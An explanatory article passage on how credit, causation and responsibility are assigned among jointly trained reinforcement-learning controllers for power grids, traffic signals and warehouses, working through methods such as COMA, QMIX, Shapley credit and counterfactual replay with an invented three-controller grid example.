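# Responsibility and human oversight in control systems made of jointly trained agents

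## What jointly trained control systems are and what it means to answer for them

A control system measures a process and adjusts it to keep it within bounds, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In a jointly trained control system, several programs share that work, and each has learned its part by trial and error alongside the others. Researchers have built such systems for power grids, traffic signals and warehouses, where a single controller would have to search a very large number of possible actions. Each program's behaviour depends on what the others do, so a blackout or a traffic jam may have no single cause, but someone will still have to explain it.

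In this field, an agent is a learned controller, a program that receives observations, such as line loads or queue lengths, and chooses actions. The people who supervise, advise or override agents are operators, even when their company calls them remote assistance agents. An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps what it has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In most current systems, this rule is stored as the numerical settings of a neural network. At each step, a formula chosen by the designers produces a reward, a number that is high when things go well and low when they go badly. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to get more reward. Joint training puts several agents in the same environment and adjusts their policies there, so that each adapts to the others' behaviour. When the agents learn from rewards, researchers call this multi-agent reinforcement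 learning, or MARL.

### Three uses, mostly in simulation

Power grids show most clearly why anyone would want jointly trained control systems. A transmission line can carry only so much power, and a long overload can damage or disconnect it. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes operators' two main remedies. They can throw switches inside a substation to reroute the power, or have generators change their output. Changing output costs money. Switching is almost free, but a single large substation can have more than 65,000 possible configurations, and no known method finds the best one at scale.

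Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, split control of a power grid among several agents. They built their test environment with grid operators, using simulation software from RTE, the French transmission company. Each agent controls a group of substations, and the largest version divides 118 substations among eleven agents. Every five simulated minutes, all the agents act at once and receive the same reward. In the switching tasks, that reward favours keeping the grid up and penalises overloads and costs. In tests on a 14-substation grid, the best method kept the power on for an average of 79% of the time, compared with 18% for a controller that did nothing. On the 118-substation grid, the same method failed at switching, though it did better at adjusting generators. These results all come from simulation, and Marchesini and colleagues say that agents trained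 on the benchmark cannot be deployed directly.

Work with grid companies has also been limited to test networks so far. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which regional agents propose actions and a coordinating agent picks the one to carry out. The team, which includes two employees of the grid operator TenneT, tested it on two simulated grids, of 5 and 14 substations. The design complicates explaining a failure, because one agent may have suggested the switching action that caused it and another chosen it. LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, listed a talk for its September summit in Berlin that presented reinforcement learning as a way to advise control room operators rather than control the grid autonomously, with a live demonstration on a benchmark network.

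Traffic signal control divides naturally into one agent per intersection. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) uses a modelled grid of nine intersections. Each agent sees traffic near its own intersection and some signal information from its neighbours, then chooses one of eight signal phases. The reward is the sum of the nine local rewards. All nine agents run the same policy, so a flaw in what they have learned is present at every intersection. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) used a simulation calibrated with traffic data from Coral Gables, Florida. Their jointly learning signals cut average travel delay along the corridor by between 4.9% and 19.9%, depending on the time period, compared with conventional signals that respond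 to detected vehicles.

One learned signal controller, *Traffic-R1*, does run on real streets. It is a small language model, trained with reinforcement learning, that manages signals for over 55,000 drivers a day and has shortened average queues by more than 5%. Its intersections coordinate by communicating, but communication alone does not make them jointly trained. The deployment is stronger evidence that cities will let a learned controller manage their signals than of how jointly trained controllers behave.

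In warehouse systems, an agent can be something other than a robot. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025), all at Amazon Robotics, treat each package destination as an agent. Robots drop packages into chutes, and every five minutes the agents request chutes for their destinations. An optimiser then divides the limited number of chutes among them. The larger test had 120 destinations and 187 chutes, with package flows typical of Amazon's sites, but it was again a simulation. A policy trained on one year's flows did worse on those of other years. Training against the worst of 21 historical patterns cut the rate at which packages had to go round again by about 80% on average. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos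 (2026) train policies for the robots themselves, which are arranged in groups and must cope with lost messages. Their results are also from simulations.

Two other warehouse systems look similar but differ in ways that affect who did what. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* describes a single neural network that sets priorities for the whole fleet, after which a conventional planner moves the robots. The system raised throughput by about 25% in simulation but is "still far away from real-world deployment". Amazon's *DeepFleet* (2025) comes closest to real operations because its models learned from records of the movements of hundreds of thousands of working robots. However, the models did not learn by earning rewards together, and the published evaluation measures how well they predict.

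The gap between simulation and real-world use is wide across the field. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) cites two independent surveys, covering power grids, traffic control, smart factories and connected vehicles, that both found deployment was still a major challenge. Researchers therefore have few real incidents to study where jointly trained agents caused a loss, and most of what they know about explaining such losses comes from models.

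### The standard model

The usual model has an unwieldy name: the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents act at the same moments. Each sees only part of the situation. Their combined actions, together with chance, determine what happens next, and one common outcome measures how well they have done. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and the present actions, and not on anything earlier. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write the model as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of parts:

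$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \{1,\dots,n\}, \mathcal{A}, P, \mathcal{O}, \Omega, T, \sigma)$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states. For a grid, a state would include the load on every line and the position of every switch.
- $\{1,\dots,n\}$ is the set of agents.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions. A joint action $a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$ contains one choice for each agent.
- $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that state $s$ turns into state $s'$ when the agents take joint action $a$.
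- $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of joint observations, and $\Omega(s,o)$ is the probability that the agents receive joint observation $o$ in state $s$.
- $T$ is the number of time steps, and $\sigma$ gives the probabilities of the starting states.

The reward does not appear in the list because Triantafyllou and colleagues include it in what the agents observe. *MARL2GRID-TR* gives the reward its own symbol, $R(s,a)$, and the agents share the aim of maximising the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. $R$ depends on the joint action and is a single number for the whole team, so it does not show which agent deserved it.

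A policy now has an exact form. Each agent has an information state $\iota_i$, which holds whatever it retains of what it has seen and done, and its policy $\pi_i$ turns that into probabilities over its actions. The policies combine by multiplication:

$$\pi(a \mid \iota_1,\dots,\iota_n) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid \iota_1)\cdots\pi_n(a_n \mid \iota_n)$$

The product means that when the agents act, each chooses on its own information, without first seeing what the others choose. Any coordination comes from what they learned beforehand or from something in their observations. Among other simplifications, the model assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas real generators adjust smoothly.

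### An invented example with two incidents

In this invented example, three grid controllers, A, B and C, learned their policies through joint training. When a line overloads, each controller either reroutes power or holds back, and all three act at the same time. If at least two reroute, the overload clears. Otherwise the loss is 100. Rerouting itself adds no loss.

In incident 1, A, B and C all hold back. Before incident 2, the company updates only B, and A and C still run the policies they learned alongside the old B. This time, A reroutes, and B and C hold back.

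| | A | B | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident 1 | holds back | holds back | holds back | 100 |
| Incident 2 | reroutes | holds back (updated since training) | holds back | 100 |

Real grids are more complicated than this example. In their larger simulated grids, Marchesini and colleagues found that actions that relieved lines locally often overloaded distant ones. Switching may also wear the equipment, and engineers disagree about how often it can be done before that happens. The example leaves out these complications so that readers have only three choices and one update to argue about.

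### Four questions about one failure

Someone who asks "who was responsible?" after incident 2 could be asking which agent earned the reward, which action changed the outcome, how much of the loss to attribute to each agent, or which person must answer for the incident. These questions have different answers, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Credit is assigned during training. The agents share a reward, so the learning algorithm has to work out how much each agent's action contributed to that reward before it can adjust the right policy in the right direction. This is called credit assignment. It produces a training signal, typically built up over many episodes, that doesn't need to be a fair judgment of any one of them. In incident 2 of the example, A, B and C would all receive a penalty of 100, although only A rerouted. An action that earns credit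 can also be unsafe. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, therefore measures two quantities separately. An agent makes a positive causal contribution if its action helps another agent do something good for the team. It bears causal responsibility to the extent that its action created risk that a safer action would have avoided. A car that brakes hard to let another merge may well score on both, which a single number would hide. Both quantities are used to improve the agents during training, so even *CARGO*'s "responsibility" is not a finding about a particular crash.

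Causation concerns a particular event. Triantafyllou and colleagues begin from the but-for test, under which an action, or a set of actions, caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. An actual cause is, roughly, an action or a smallest set of actions that passes this test, though the exact definition is disputed. Applying the test requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same incident had one or more actions been different. The agent that seems most obviously at fault may not be. In an example from *Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility Attribution in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, 2023), a driver waits too long at a junction. The agent in charge of that junction may have made a mistake, or earlier decisions at other junctions may have left it no way to avoid the delay.

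Once the causes are known, each agent can be assigned a degree of responsibility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close it came to being decisive. The degrees of several agents need not sum to 1. A blame share is the part of a total loss that a stated rule assigns to one agent. The causal facts do not determine the rule, so someone has to choose it and decide what should count. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, addresses how to allocate responsibility fairly when agents differ in what they were capable of doing. Two investigators could agree on every event in incident 2 and still charge C different amounts because they chose different rules.

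The literature does not use "blame" and "responsibility" consistently. Triantafyllou notes that an earlier paper from the same project used "blame" where the later summary uses "responsibility". Triantafyllou and colleagues also point out that in a well-known 2004 account by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, an agent's degree of blame depends on what it believed about the situation, while its degree of responsibility does not. Readers should therefore check what a number labelled "blame" or "responsibility" measures before using it.

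Accountability is the duty of a person or an organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Triantafyllou writes of holding agents accountable, but a controller cannot appear before an inquiry or compensate a customer, however high its score. The scores can help the people who are accountable. Triantafyllou and colleagues call analysis after the event central to accountability, and an honest explanation of incident 2 would seem to need it. Even if the analysis showed that B's choice was decisive, the company would still have to say who approved the update, who decided to leave A and C unchanged, and who was watching the grid that day. What the law requires of these people is a separate question.

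### Looking back and assigning duties in advance

Triantafyllou distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, for one specific outcome that has already occurred, from forward-looking responsibility, for what is expected to happen over all the ways that events could unfold. With traffic lights, the first concerns a particular jam, and the second concerns each agent's share of the total extra time that drivers can expect to wait. An agent can do badly on one measure and well on the other, since a controller with a poor policy may have had nothing to do with the jam, and a generally good one may have caused it by a rare mistake. The forward-looking measure is a sensible guide to which policy to retrain first, but a poor basis for explaining to a particular driver what happened.

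Assigning duties in advance goes further than forecasting because the duties fall on people. A company can decide who must approve a change to a single controller, who tests the changed controller together with the others, who may override it, and who keeps the records. In the example, if the company had assigned an engineer before the update to test the new B with the old A and C, an investigator could ask whether that engineer ran the test and what the result was. Without that assignment, an investigator could still reconstruct the incident and divide up the 100, but would find no one whose job was to prevent the incident.

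## How training together ties each agent's behaviour to the others

An engineer who tested the new B alone could easily miss the fault behind incident 2. In joint training, an agent learns what works with its current partners, so its policy may work well with them but poorly with others. This dependence comes partly from the shared environment and partly from designers' choices, including how they turn one team reward into a separate learning signal for each agent.

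### An environment that changes as the others learn

The simplest way to train A, B and C is to let each learn independently from the shared reward. The other two controllers are then part of A's environment, along with the weather and the demand for power. When B changes its policy, A's environment changes too, which researchers call non-stationarity. An action that used to work for A may then stop working even though nothing on the grid has changed.

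*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) explains that an agent may receive "spurious" rewards, which come from actions its teammates took out of its sight. The paper cites 1998 work by Claus and Boutilier in which independent learners failed at a game with only two players and three actions each, because they could not tell a partner's experiments from chance.

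Non-stationarity also removes a mathematical guarantee of convergence. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the long-run reward that follows each action, and its estimates converge when a single agent explores enough. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) note in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that several agents using Q-learning independently have no such guarantee, however long they explore, but that the method often does surprisingly well in practice.

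Grid control offers some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. De Mol and colleagues compared versions of their design in which the coordinator, the regional agents or both were learning. They expected that training both levels might cause instability, and their best version trained only the coordinator. Its regional agents simulated every available switching action and proposed the one that left the lowest maximum line load. But because they followed this fixed rule, they made sensible proposals from the start of training, which may explain much of the advantage. The version in which both levels learned still beat a single learning agent on the 14-substation grid.

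### One reward for the whole team

Because the agents share every penalty, one of them can learn the wrong lesson. If A correctly reroutes during training while B and C both try holding back, the learning algorithm makes A less likely to reroute next time. Such errors may average out over many episodes, but Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) warn in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that the learning signal becomes very noisy when there are many agents, because any of them may be exploring at a given moment.

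An agent trained on a shared reward can also learn to do nothing. Sunehag and colleagues describe a two-player football team that is rewarded for goals. Once one player becomes the better scorer, shots by the other lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. They call this the "lazy agent" problem. In their experiments, it appeared when they trained one central learner to control both agents, and only one ended up active. An idle agent may go unnoticed while its partners cope. If A and B had dealt with every overload in training, C might never have learned to help, and the company would have less protection than three controllers seem to provide.

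The same thing happens in teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of models on mathematics problems, in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. Under a shared reward, both models receive the same signal even if one contributed little or made the answer worse. In some pairings, the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker.

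### Information and weights that agents share in training

Designers can reduce the noise by giving the learning algorithm more information than the agents get. Foerster and colleagues use a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state and joint action. During training, the critic receives the full state and every agent's actions, while each agent's policy receives only what that agent has observed and done. The designers no longer need the critic after training. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. *LangMARL* (2026) applies it to language models. A critic reads the whole episode and writes feedback for each agent in ordinary language, but the agents later work without access to the whole episode.

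An investigator should therefore be careful with a critic's estimates. In incident 2, a critic could rate C's holding back as a clear mistake because the critic's inputs include A's rerouting, which C did not see when it chose. If C's observations were the same whether or not A was rerouting, training could not have taught C to tell the two situations apart.

Agents often share weights too, meaning the numerical settings of their networks. Foerster and colleagues trained one policy network for all agents and gave each agent an identifying number as part of its input. Sunehag and colleagues define the property that results when there are no identifiers. If $p$ is any reordering of the agents and $\bar h$ lists what each has observed and done, then

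$$\pi(p(\bar h)) = p(\pi(\bar h))$$

If two agents swap observations, they also swap behaviour. Every agent has the same skills, which helps to prevent lazy agents. When a task needs specialists, designers add a label for each agent's role. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses prompts as these labels, so that a single language model acts as both the planner and the workers that carry out the plan.

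When the agents share weights, correcting A's mistake also changes B and C. It makes little sense to ask what B alone had learned, because B is the shared network with its own label and position on the grid. To update B alone, the company in the example would have to give B its own copy of the weights, and B would then no longer act as A would in its place.

### Conventions that only some partners know

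Drivers can keep to the left or to the right, and either works as long as everyone does the same. Jointly trained agents can learn conventions of this kind. Rashid and colleagues describe a small game in which two agents each choose between two actions, here called X and Y:

| | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses X | 2 | 1 |
| Agent chooses Y | 1 | 8 |

Suppose one pair of agents has learned to play X and another has learned to play Y. The first pair earns 2, and neither member can do better by switching alone. The second pair earns 8. If the pairs exchange a member, both new pairs earn only 1. None of the agents has changed or broken down, and each would still pass a test with its old partner. Good results with familiar partners are therefore weak evidence about results with unfamiliar ones, though this example doesn't show how often grid controllers learn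 such conventions.

### Difference rewards and COMA

Most methods of credit assignment compare what happened with what would have happened had one agent acted differently. The oldest of those still in common use is the difference reward, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. In the form that Foerster and colleagues give, agent $a$ receives

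$$D^a = r(s,\mathbf{u}) - r(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},c^a))$$

where $r$ is the team reward, $s$ the state, $\mathbf{u}$ the joint action, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ the actions of everyone else, and $c^a$ a default action that replaces what $a$ did. In the grid example, the reward is −100 if the overload persists and 0 if it clears. With holding back as the default, the difference reward for rerouting depends entirely on the partners:

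| Partners already rerouting | Team reward if the agent holds back | Team reward if it reroutes | Difference reward for rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In incident 1, every agent is in the top row. Each has a difference reward of 0 because no agent could have helped by changing its behaviour alone, so training gives them no signal to leave this pattern. If one partner were already rerouting, the signal would be 100.

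Exploration can get the team out of the pattern that caused incident 1, but only slowly. Suppose that each controller tries rerouting at random 1% of the time. The chance that exactly one of A's two partners is rerouting at a given moment is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, so rerouting gains A an average of 1.98. Such a small gain is hard to detect among the noise. If each use of the switches also carried a penalty of 2, rerouting would leave A slightly worse off on average, and the three controllers would be learning to stay in the pattern.

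Foerster and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which default to choose. The choice can change the scores greatly, as Incident 2 shows. With holding back as the default, all three agents score 0, because B and C took the default action and A's rerouting changed nothing. With rerouting as the default, A still scores 0, but B and C each score −100.

Their own method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients or COMA, needs no default. It compares the action taken with the average over what the agent might have done under its current policy, with everyone else's actions unchanged:

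$$A^a = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - b^a, \qquad b^a = \sum_{v} \pi^a(v\mid\tau^a)\,Q(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},v))$$

Here $Q$ is the critic's estimate of future reward, $\tau^a$ is what agent $a$ has observed and done, and $v$ stands for each action it could take. The average, $b^a$, is called the counterfactual baseline. Subtracting it reduces noise in the policy's updates without changing their average direction. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on combat in the video game StarCraft, where it did significantly better than other methods that train a policy with a critic.

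The baseline makes an agent's credit depend on its own policy. In incident 2, B held back when rerouting would have cleared the overload. If the critic is perfect and B's policy reroutes with probability $p$ in that situation, B's credit for holding back is −100$p$. A controller that reroutes 90% of the time would receive −90 for this lapse, and one that reroutes 5% of the time would receive only −5, although the action and the loss are the same. This makes sense in training, which adjusts a policy from its current state, but it would be a strange way to judge fault.

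### Splitting the team's value: VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition takes a different approach, in which the algorithm learns a value for each agent such that the values combine into the team's. In the value-decomposition networks (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, they simply add up:

$$Q(\bar h,\bar a) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tilde Q_i(h^i,a^i)$$

Each agent can then act alone by choosing the action with the highest individual value. But a sum cannot represent actions that matter only in combination. If training covers all eight joint actions in the grid example equally often, the best-fitting sum gives each agent 50 for rerouting, whatever its partners do, although the true contribution is always either 0 or 100. The figure also depends on how often partners reroute during training, and falls to 1.98 if they do so only 1% of the time.

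QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, relaxes the sum. It requires only that the team's value never falls when an agent's own value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a$$

QMIX trains agents together under a monotonicity condition, which requires that the estimated value of the joint action never fall when one agent's own estimated value rises. The best joint action then consists of each agent's own best action, so the agents can still choose separately. QMIX combines the agents' values with a mixing network and enforces the condition by keeping that network's weights at or above zero. Other networks set those weights from the full state. After training, the designers can discard the mixing network and the networks that set its weights. QMIX did better than COMA, VDN and independent learners on a set of StarCraft II combat tasks.

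QMIX can represent the grid example, since rerouting there never makes things worse. It can't represent the game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 8, because which action is better depends on what the partner does at the same moment. QMIX's values are therefore least reliable in situations that give rise to conventions. Real grids could easily produce such situations, for example if either of two switching actions would relieve a line but both together would overload another.

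### Shapley-based credit

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages an agent's contribution over all the groups that it could join. For agent $m$ in a team $\mathcal N$, where $v(S)$ is what group $S$ achieves,

$$\phi_m(v) = \sum_{S\subseteq\mathcal N\setminus\{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|\mathcal N|-|S|-1)!}{|\mathcal N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{m\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

If all three grid controllers reroute, they avoid a loss of 100. The Shapley value divides the credit by averaging what each controller adds over every order in which they could join. The second to join clears the overload, and each controller is second in a third of the orders, so each receives 33.3. The shares add up to the whole, which is one reason people also use the Shapley value to divide blame. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) and *SHAQ* (2021) built it into multi-agent training, using approximations because the number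 of possible groups grows quickly with the number of agents.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* applies a much simplified version of the idea to language models. It removes one worker at a time from a finished episode and checks whether the answer is still right. In the grid example, this would give every controller 0 when all three reroute, since any two are enough. Even so, the method raised the average score on four question-answering benchmarks to 32.6, from 30.8 for the best competing method, and cut the proportion of harmful sub-agents from 5.48% to 4.40%. A credit signal can therefore be useful for training even if it doesn't accurately measure what each agent contributed.

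### What researchers use now

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 applies these comparisons to language models. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works, including benchmarks and older foundational work. Of these, 23 assign credit or some other learning signal to whole agents, 10 to roles, 8 to an orchestrator (a model that divides a task and delegates the parts), 5 to single turns and only 2 to single messages. Ten use a purely shared reward, and 15 use a hybrid. Zhang warns against treating the counts as a census of the field.

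Individual credit can improve a team's results, but not always, as Li and colleagues found with teams of two models, a Thinker and a Solver. They reward the Thinker with the joint result minus what the Solver achieves alone, so a redundant Thinker gets 0 and no longer benefits from the Solver's work. In one comparison, this raised accuracy on the main test by between 1 and 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models. On a set of competition problems, the smallest model rose from 20% to 35%, but another fell from 57.5% to 45%.

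In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object to removing agents at all, because the remaining agents then read something they would never normally see. Extra runs do not correct the resulting bias. Their method, C3, goes back to a point in a recorded conversation, substitutes another message that the same agent might have written, and lets the team continue to the end. It repeats this several times and compares the average results. In a two-agent team, C3's ranking of alternative messages correlated at 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. The approach works only if the recording contains everything that affects what happens next. Text-based teams can meet that condition. For a physical grid, which can't return to an earlier moment, the method would depend on a simulator.

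De Mol and colleagues' design for power grids assigns credit more crudely. A regional agent receives a reward only if the coordinator selects its proposal, so some agents gain much more experience than others. To compensate, the team delayed each round of training until every agent had collected a minimum amount of experience or any one had collected twice that amount.

Some developers avoid the problem by not training the agents together. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the company Moonshot AI that can split a task among many sub-agents working in parallel. Only the orchestrator learns; the sub-agents are fixed copies from earlier in training. The report does name ambiguous credit as a reason, alongside a second one, training instability. A correct final answer doesn't prove that every sub-agent did well, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed. The reward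 for the orchestrator is

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success at the task. The first term rewards creating sub-agents, because an orchestrator may otherwise learn to do everything itself, much as a lazy agent leaves everything to its partner. The second rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete, to discourage the orchestrator from creating them pointlessly. Both weights shrink to zero during training.

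Freezing the sub-agents stabilizes the orchestrator's environment, but it doesn't make the final reward arrive any sooner. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026) therefore uses feedback from the sub-agents as an additional training signal for the orchestrator.

### How updating B alone leads to incident 2

Suppose that incident 2 involves a different line from incident 1. For this line, A and the old B had learned in joint training to reroute while C held back. Because this worked, training gave C no reason to learn anything else.

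The company then retrains B in a simulator, where simple programs stand in for A and C and always reroute, so the overload clears whatever B does. This puts B in the bottom row of the difference-reward table, with a signal of 0, and the reward does not preserve its habit of rerouting. B may drift towards holding back and still pass every test in that simulator. If it does, then back on the grid A still reroutes, C still holds back, the new B holds back too, and the loss is 100.

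Had the company retrained B with the real A and C, their policies held fixed, B would have been in the middle row, and the signal of 100 would have favoured rerouting. Li and colleagues prove a result about updates of this kind. If one agent changes while its partners stay the same, the team's expected performance before the update, $J_{\text{old}}$, and after it, $J_{\text{new}}$, satisfy

$$J_{\text{new}} \ge J_{\text{old}} + G - c\,\epsilon\sqrt{\delta}$$

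$G$ is the smallest improvement that the training objective predicts. The last term is a penalty that grows with $\delta$, which limits how far the new policy may differ from the old. $\epsilon$ and $c$ depend on how much a single action can matter and how far ahead the agent looks. A small enough step with a large enough predicted gain cannot make the team worse. Li and colleagues describe the theorem as idealised, since practical methods meet its conditions only approximately. Even in the ideal case, the guarantee does not hold if the company computed the gain with the wrong partners.

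Retraining B with the real partners would not fix every problem. In incident 1, both partners hold back, so nothing B learns can clear the overload while they stay fixed. At least two controllers have to change. Updating one controller at a time as a precaution could therefore leave the fault in place indefinitely.

### What an investigator can learn from training credit

Training credit estimates how much an agent's actions contributed on average, across the situations and partners that came up in training. If the company kept these figures, an investigator might find that B's credit for rerouting on this line was close to 100 during joint training and dropped to 0 in the new simulator. The investigator would then have reason to examine the stand-in programs and whoever chose them. A figure near 0 for C throughout would suggest that C had never needed to act, a weakness the company could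 have found before the incident.

The same figures can't establish what caused incident 2. C had learned always to hold back on this line, so COMA would give it a credit of 0 for holding back, even though rerouting could have prevented the loss. More accurate credit would not solve this problem. C3 simulates an alternative action several times, with fresh chance events in each run, and averages the results. If a storm had cut another line just after the controllers acted, the average would include runs without the storm, but the investigator needs to know what rerouting would have achieved given that the storm came.

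## Finding the actions that changed the outcome

To learn what rerouting would have achieved on the day of that storm, an investigator has to keep the storm the same and change only a controller's action. This is easy in a simulator that runs the same way every time. *AUDITA* (2026), for example, uses exact re-runs of a simulated multi-robot facility to establish which robots were responsible for an incident. A real grid has changing weather and demand, and many policies choose partly at random, so the investigator must first work out what part chance played.

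### Replaying an incident with the same luck

A structural causal model separates chance from everything else. Each quantity in the system has an equation with no randomness in it, and a noise variable that supplies whatever luck affects that quantity. Triantafyllou and colleagues rewrite the Dec-POMDP in this form:

$$S_t = g_S(S_{t-1},A_{t-1},U_{S_t}), \qquad O_t = g_O(S_t,U_{O_t})$$

$$I_{i,t} = g_I(O_{i,t},\,A_{i,t-1},\,I_{i,t-1},\,U_{I_{i,t}}), \qquad A_{i,t} = g_A(I_{i,t},\,U_{A_{i,t}})$$

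The state $S_t$ depends on the previous state and actions, and the observations $O_t$ depend on the state. Agent $i$'s information $I_{i,t}$ depends on its latest observation, its last action and what it already knew, and its action $A_{i,t}$ depends on that information. Each $U$ is a noise term, and once every $U$ has a value, the equations produce exactly one run.

An investigator can then replay the incident, that is, run it again with chosen actions changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the steps abduction, action and prediction:

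1. Infer the noise from the recorded run.
2. Replace the equation for the action in question with a different action.
3. Keep the noise as it was and solve the equations forward.

The investigator forces only the chosen action. Later actions still come from the agents' policies, so the agents may react to the change. In the example, the storm is part of the noise in the state equation, so it also occurs in the replay, where it may cut the line B would have used to reroute the power. In that case, rerouting would not have changed the outcome, even if it works on most days.

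### Why transition probabilities are not enough

Even a company with enough data to estimate the transition probabilities $P$ very accurately might be unable to answer some questions about a particular incident. Suppose that each of two switches relieves a line on half of all days. Both might work on windy days and fail on calm ones, or one might work on windy days and the other on calm ones. If nobody records the wind, the data look the same in both cases. But if an operator tries one switch and it fails, the other would also have failed in the first case and would have worked in the second.

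Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible next states:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability under the alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

One way to model this is to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and give each state a stretch of that range as long as its probability. If the stretches run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and state 2 occurred, the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that stretch belongs to state 3, so state 3 would have occurred. If the stretches run in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, state 4 would have occurred instead. Both models fit the table exactly, and more data of this kind could not show which is right.

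Researchers therefore add assumptions. Oberst and Sontag propose counterfactual stability, under which the outcome changes from the observed state $i$ to another state $j$ only if the alternative action raises the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$:

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

Here $p$ is a state's probability under the action taken and $p'$ is its probability under the alternative. In the example, the ratio is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. These values rule out a change to state 3, and therefore the first ordering.

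Their Gumbel-Max model always satisfies this condition. Every possible next state $s$ gets a score, the logarithm of its probability plus its own random noise from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the state with the highest score occurs:

$$S_t = \arg\max_s \{\log P(S_{t-1},A_{t-1},s) + U_s\}$$

To replay a step, an investigator infers noise that would have produced the observed state, then reuses that noise with the probabilities for the alternative action. In the four-state example, this gives a 77% chance that state 2 would still have occurred and a 23% chance of state 4. This is the third model that fits the same data, and each gives a different answer.

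The Gumbel-Max model can also give odd results. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a small case in which an alternative action would normally lead to a certain state 60% of the time. In the recorded run, the system could have entered that state but did not, yet the Gumbel-Max model raises the state's counterfactual probability to 65%. Lally and colleagues instead calculate the lowest and highest probabilities that any compatible model allows. With no assumptions, the range in this case is 0 to 1, which is useless. It narrows to exactly 60% when they assume counterfactual stability and also that a possible outcome cannot become more likely because it failed to occur.

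In practice, the transition probabilities are also estimates. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the ranges to allow for this. Its method looks for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected result to a chosen level under every model that fits the data. The Gumbel-Max model often underestimated this number. In one navigation task, the changes chosen by the new method had an average worst-case value of 34.6, against 34.7 when the true probabilities were known and −4.8 for those chosen with Gumbel-Max. All the tests used a single simulated agent, and the ranges may well be wider for a grid with many agents.

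The answer also depends on what the investigator counts as a better outcome. In another of Lally and colleagues' tasks, an agent walked into a fire. Changing one action kept it out of the fire in most replays, but it took two changes for the agent to reach its goal in over 60% of them.

### From replays to causes

If the noise is known, each replay has a definite result, so the but-for test becomes exact. A set of recorded actions is a but-for cause if changing them all would have prevented the outcome and changing only some of them would not have been enough.

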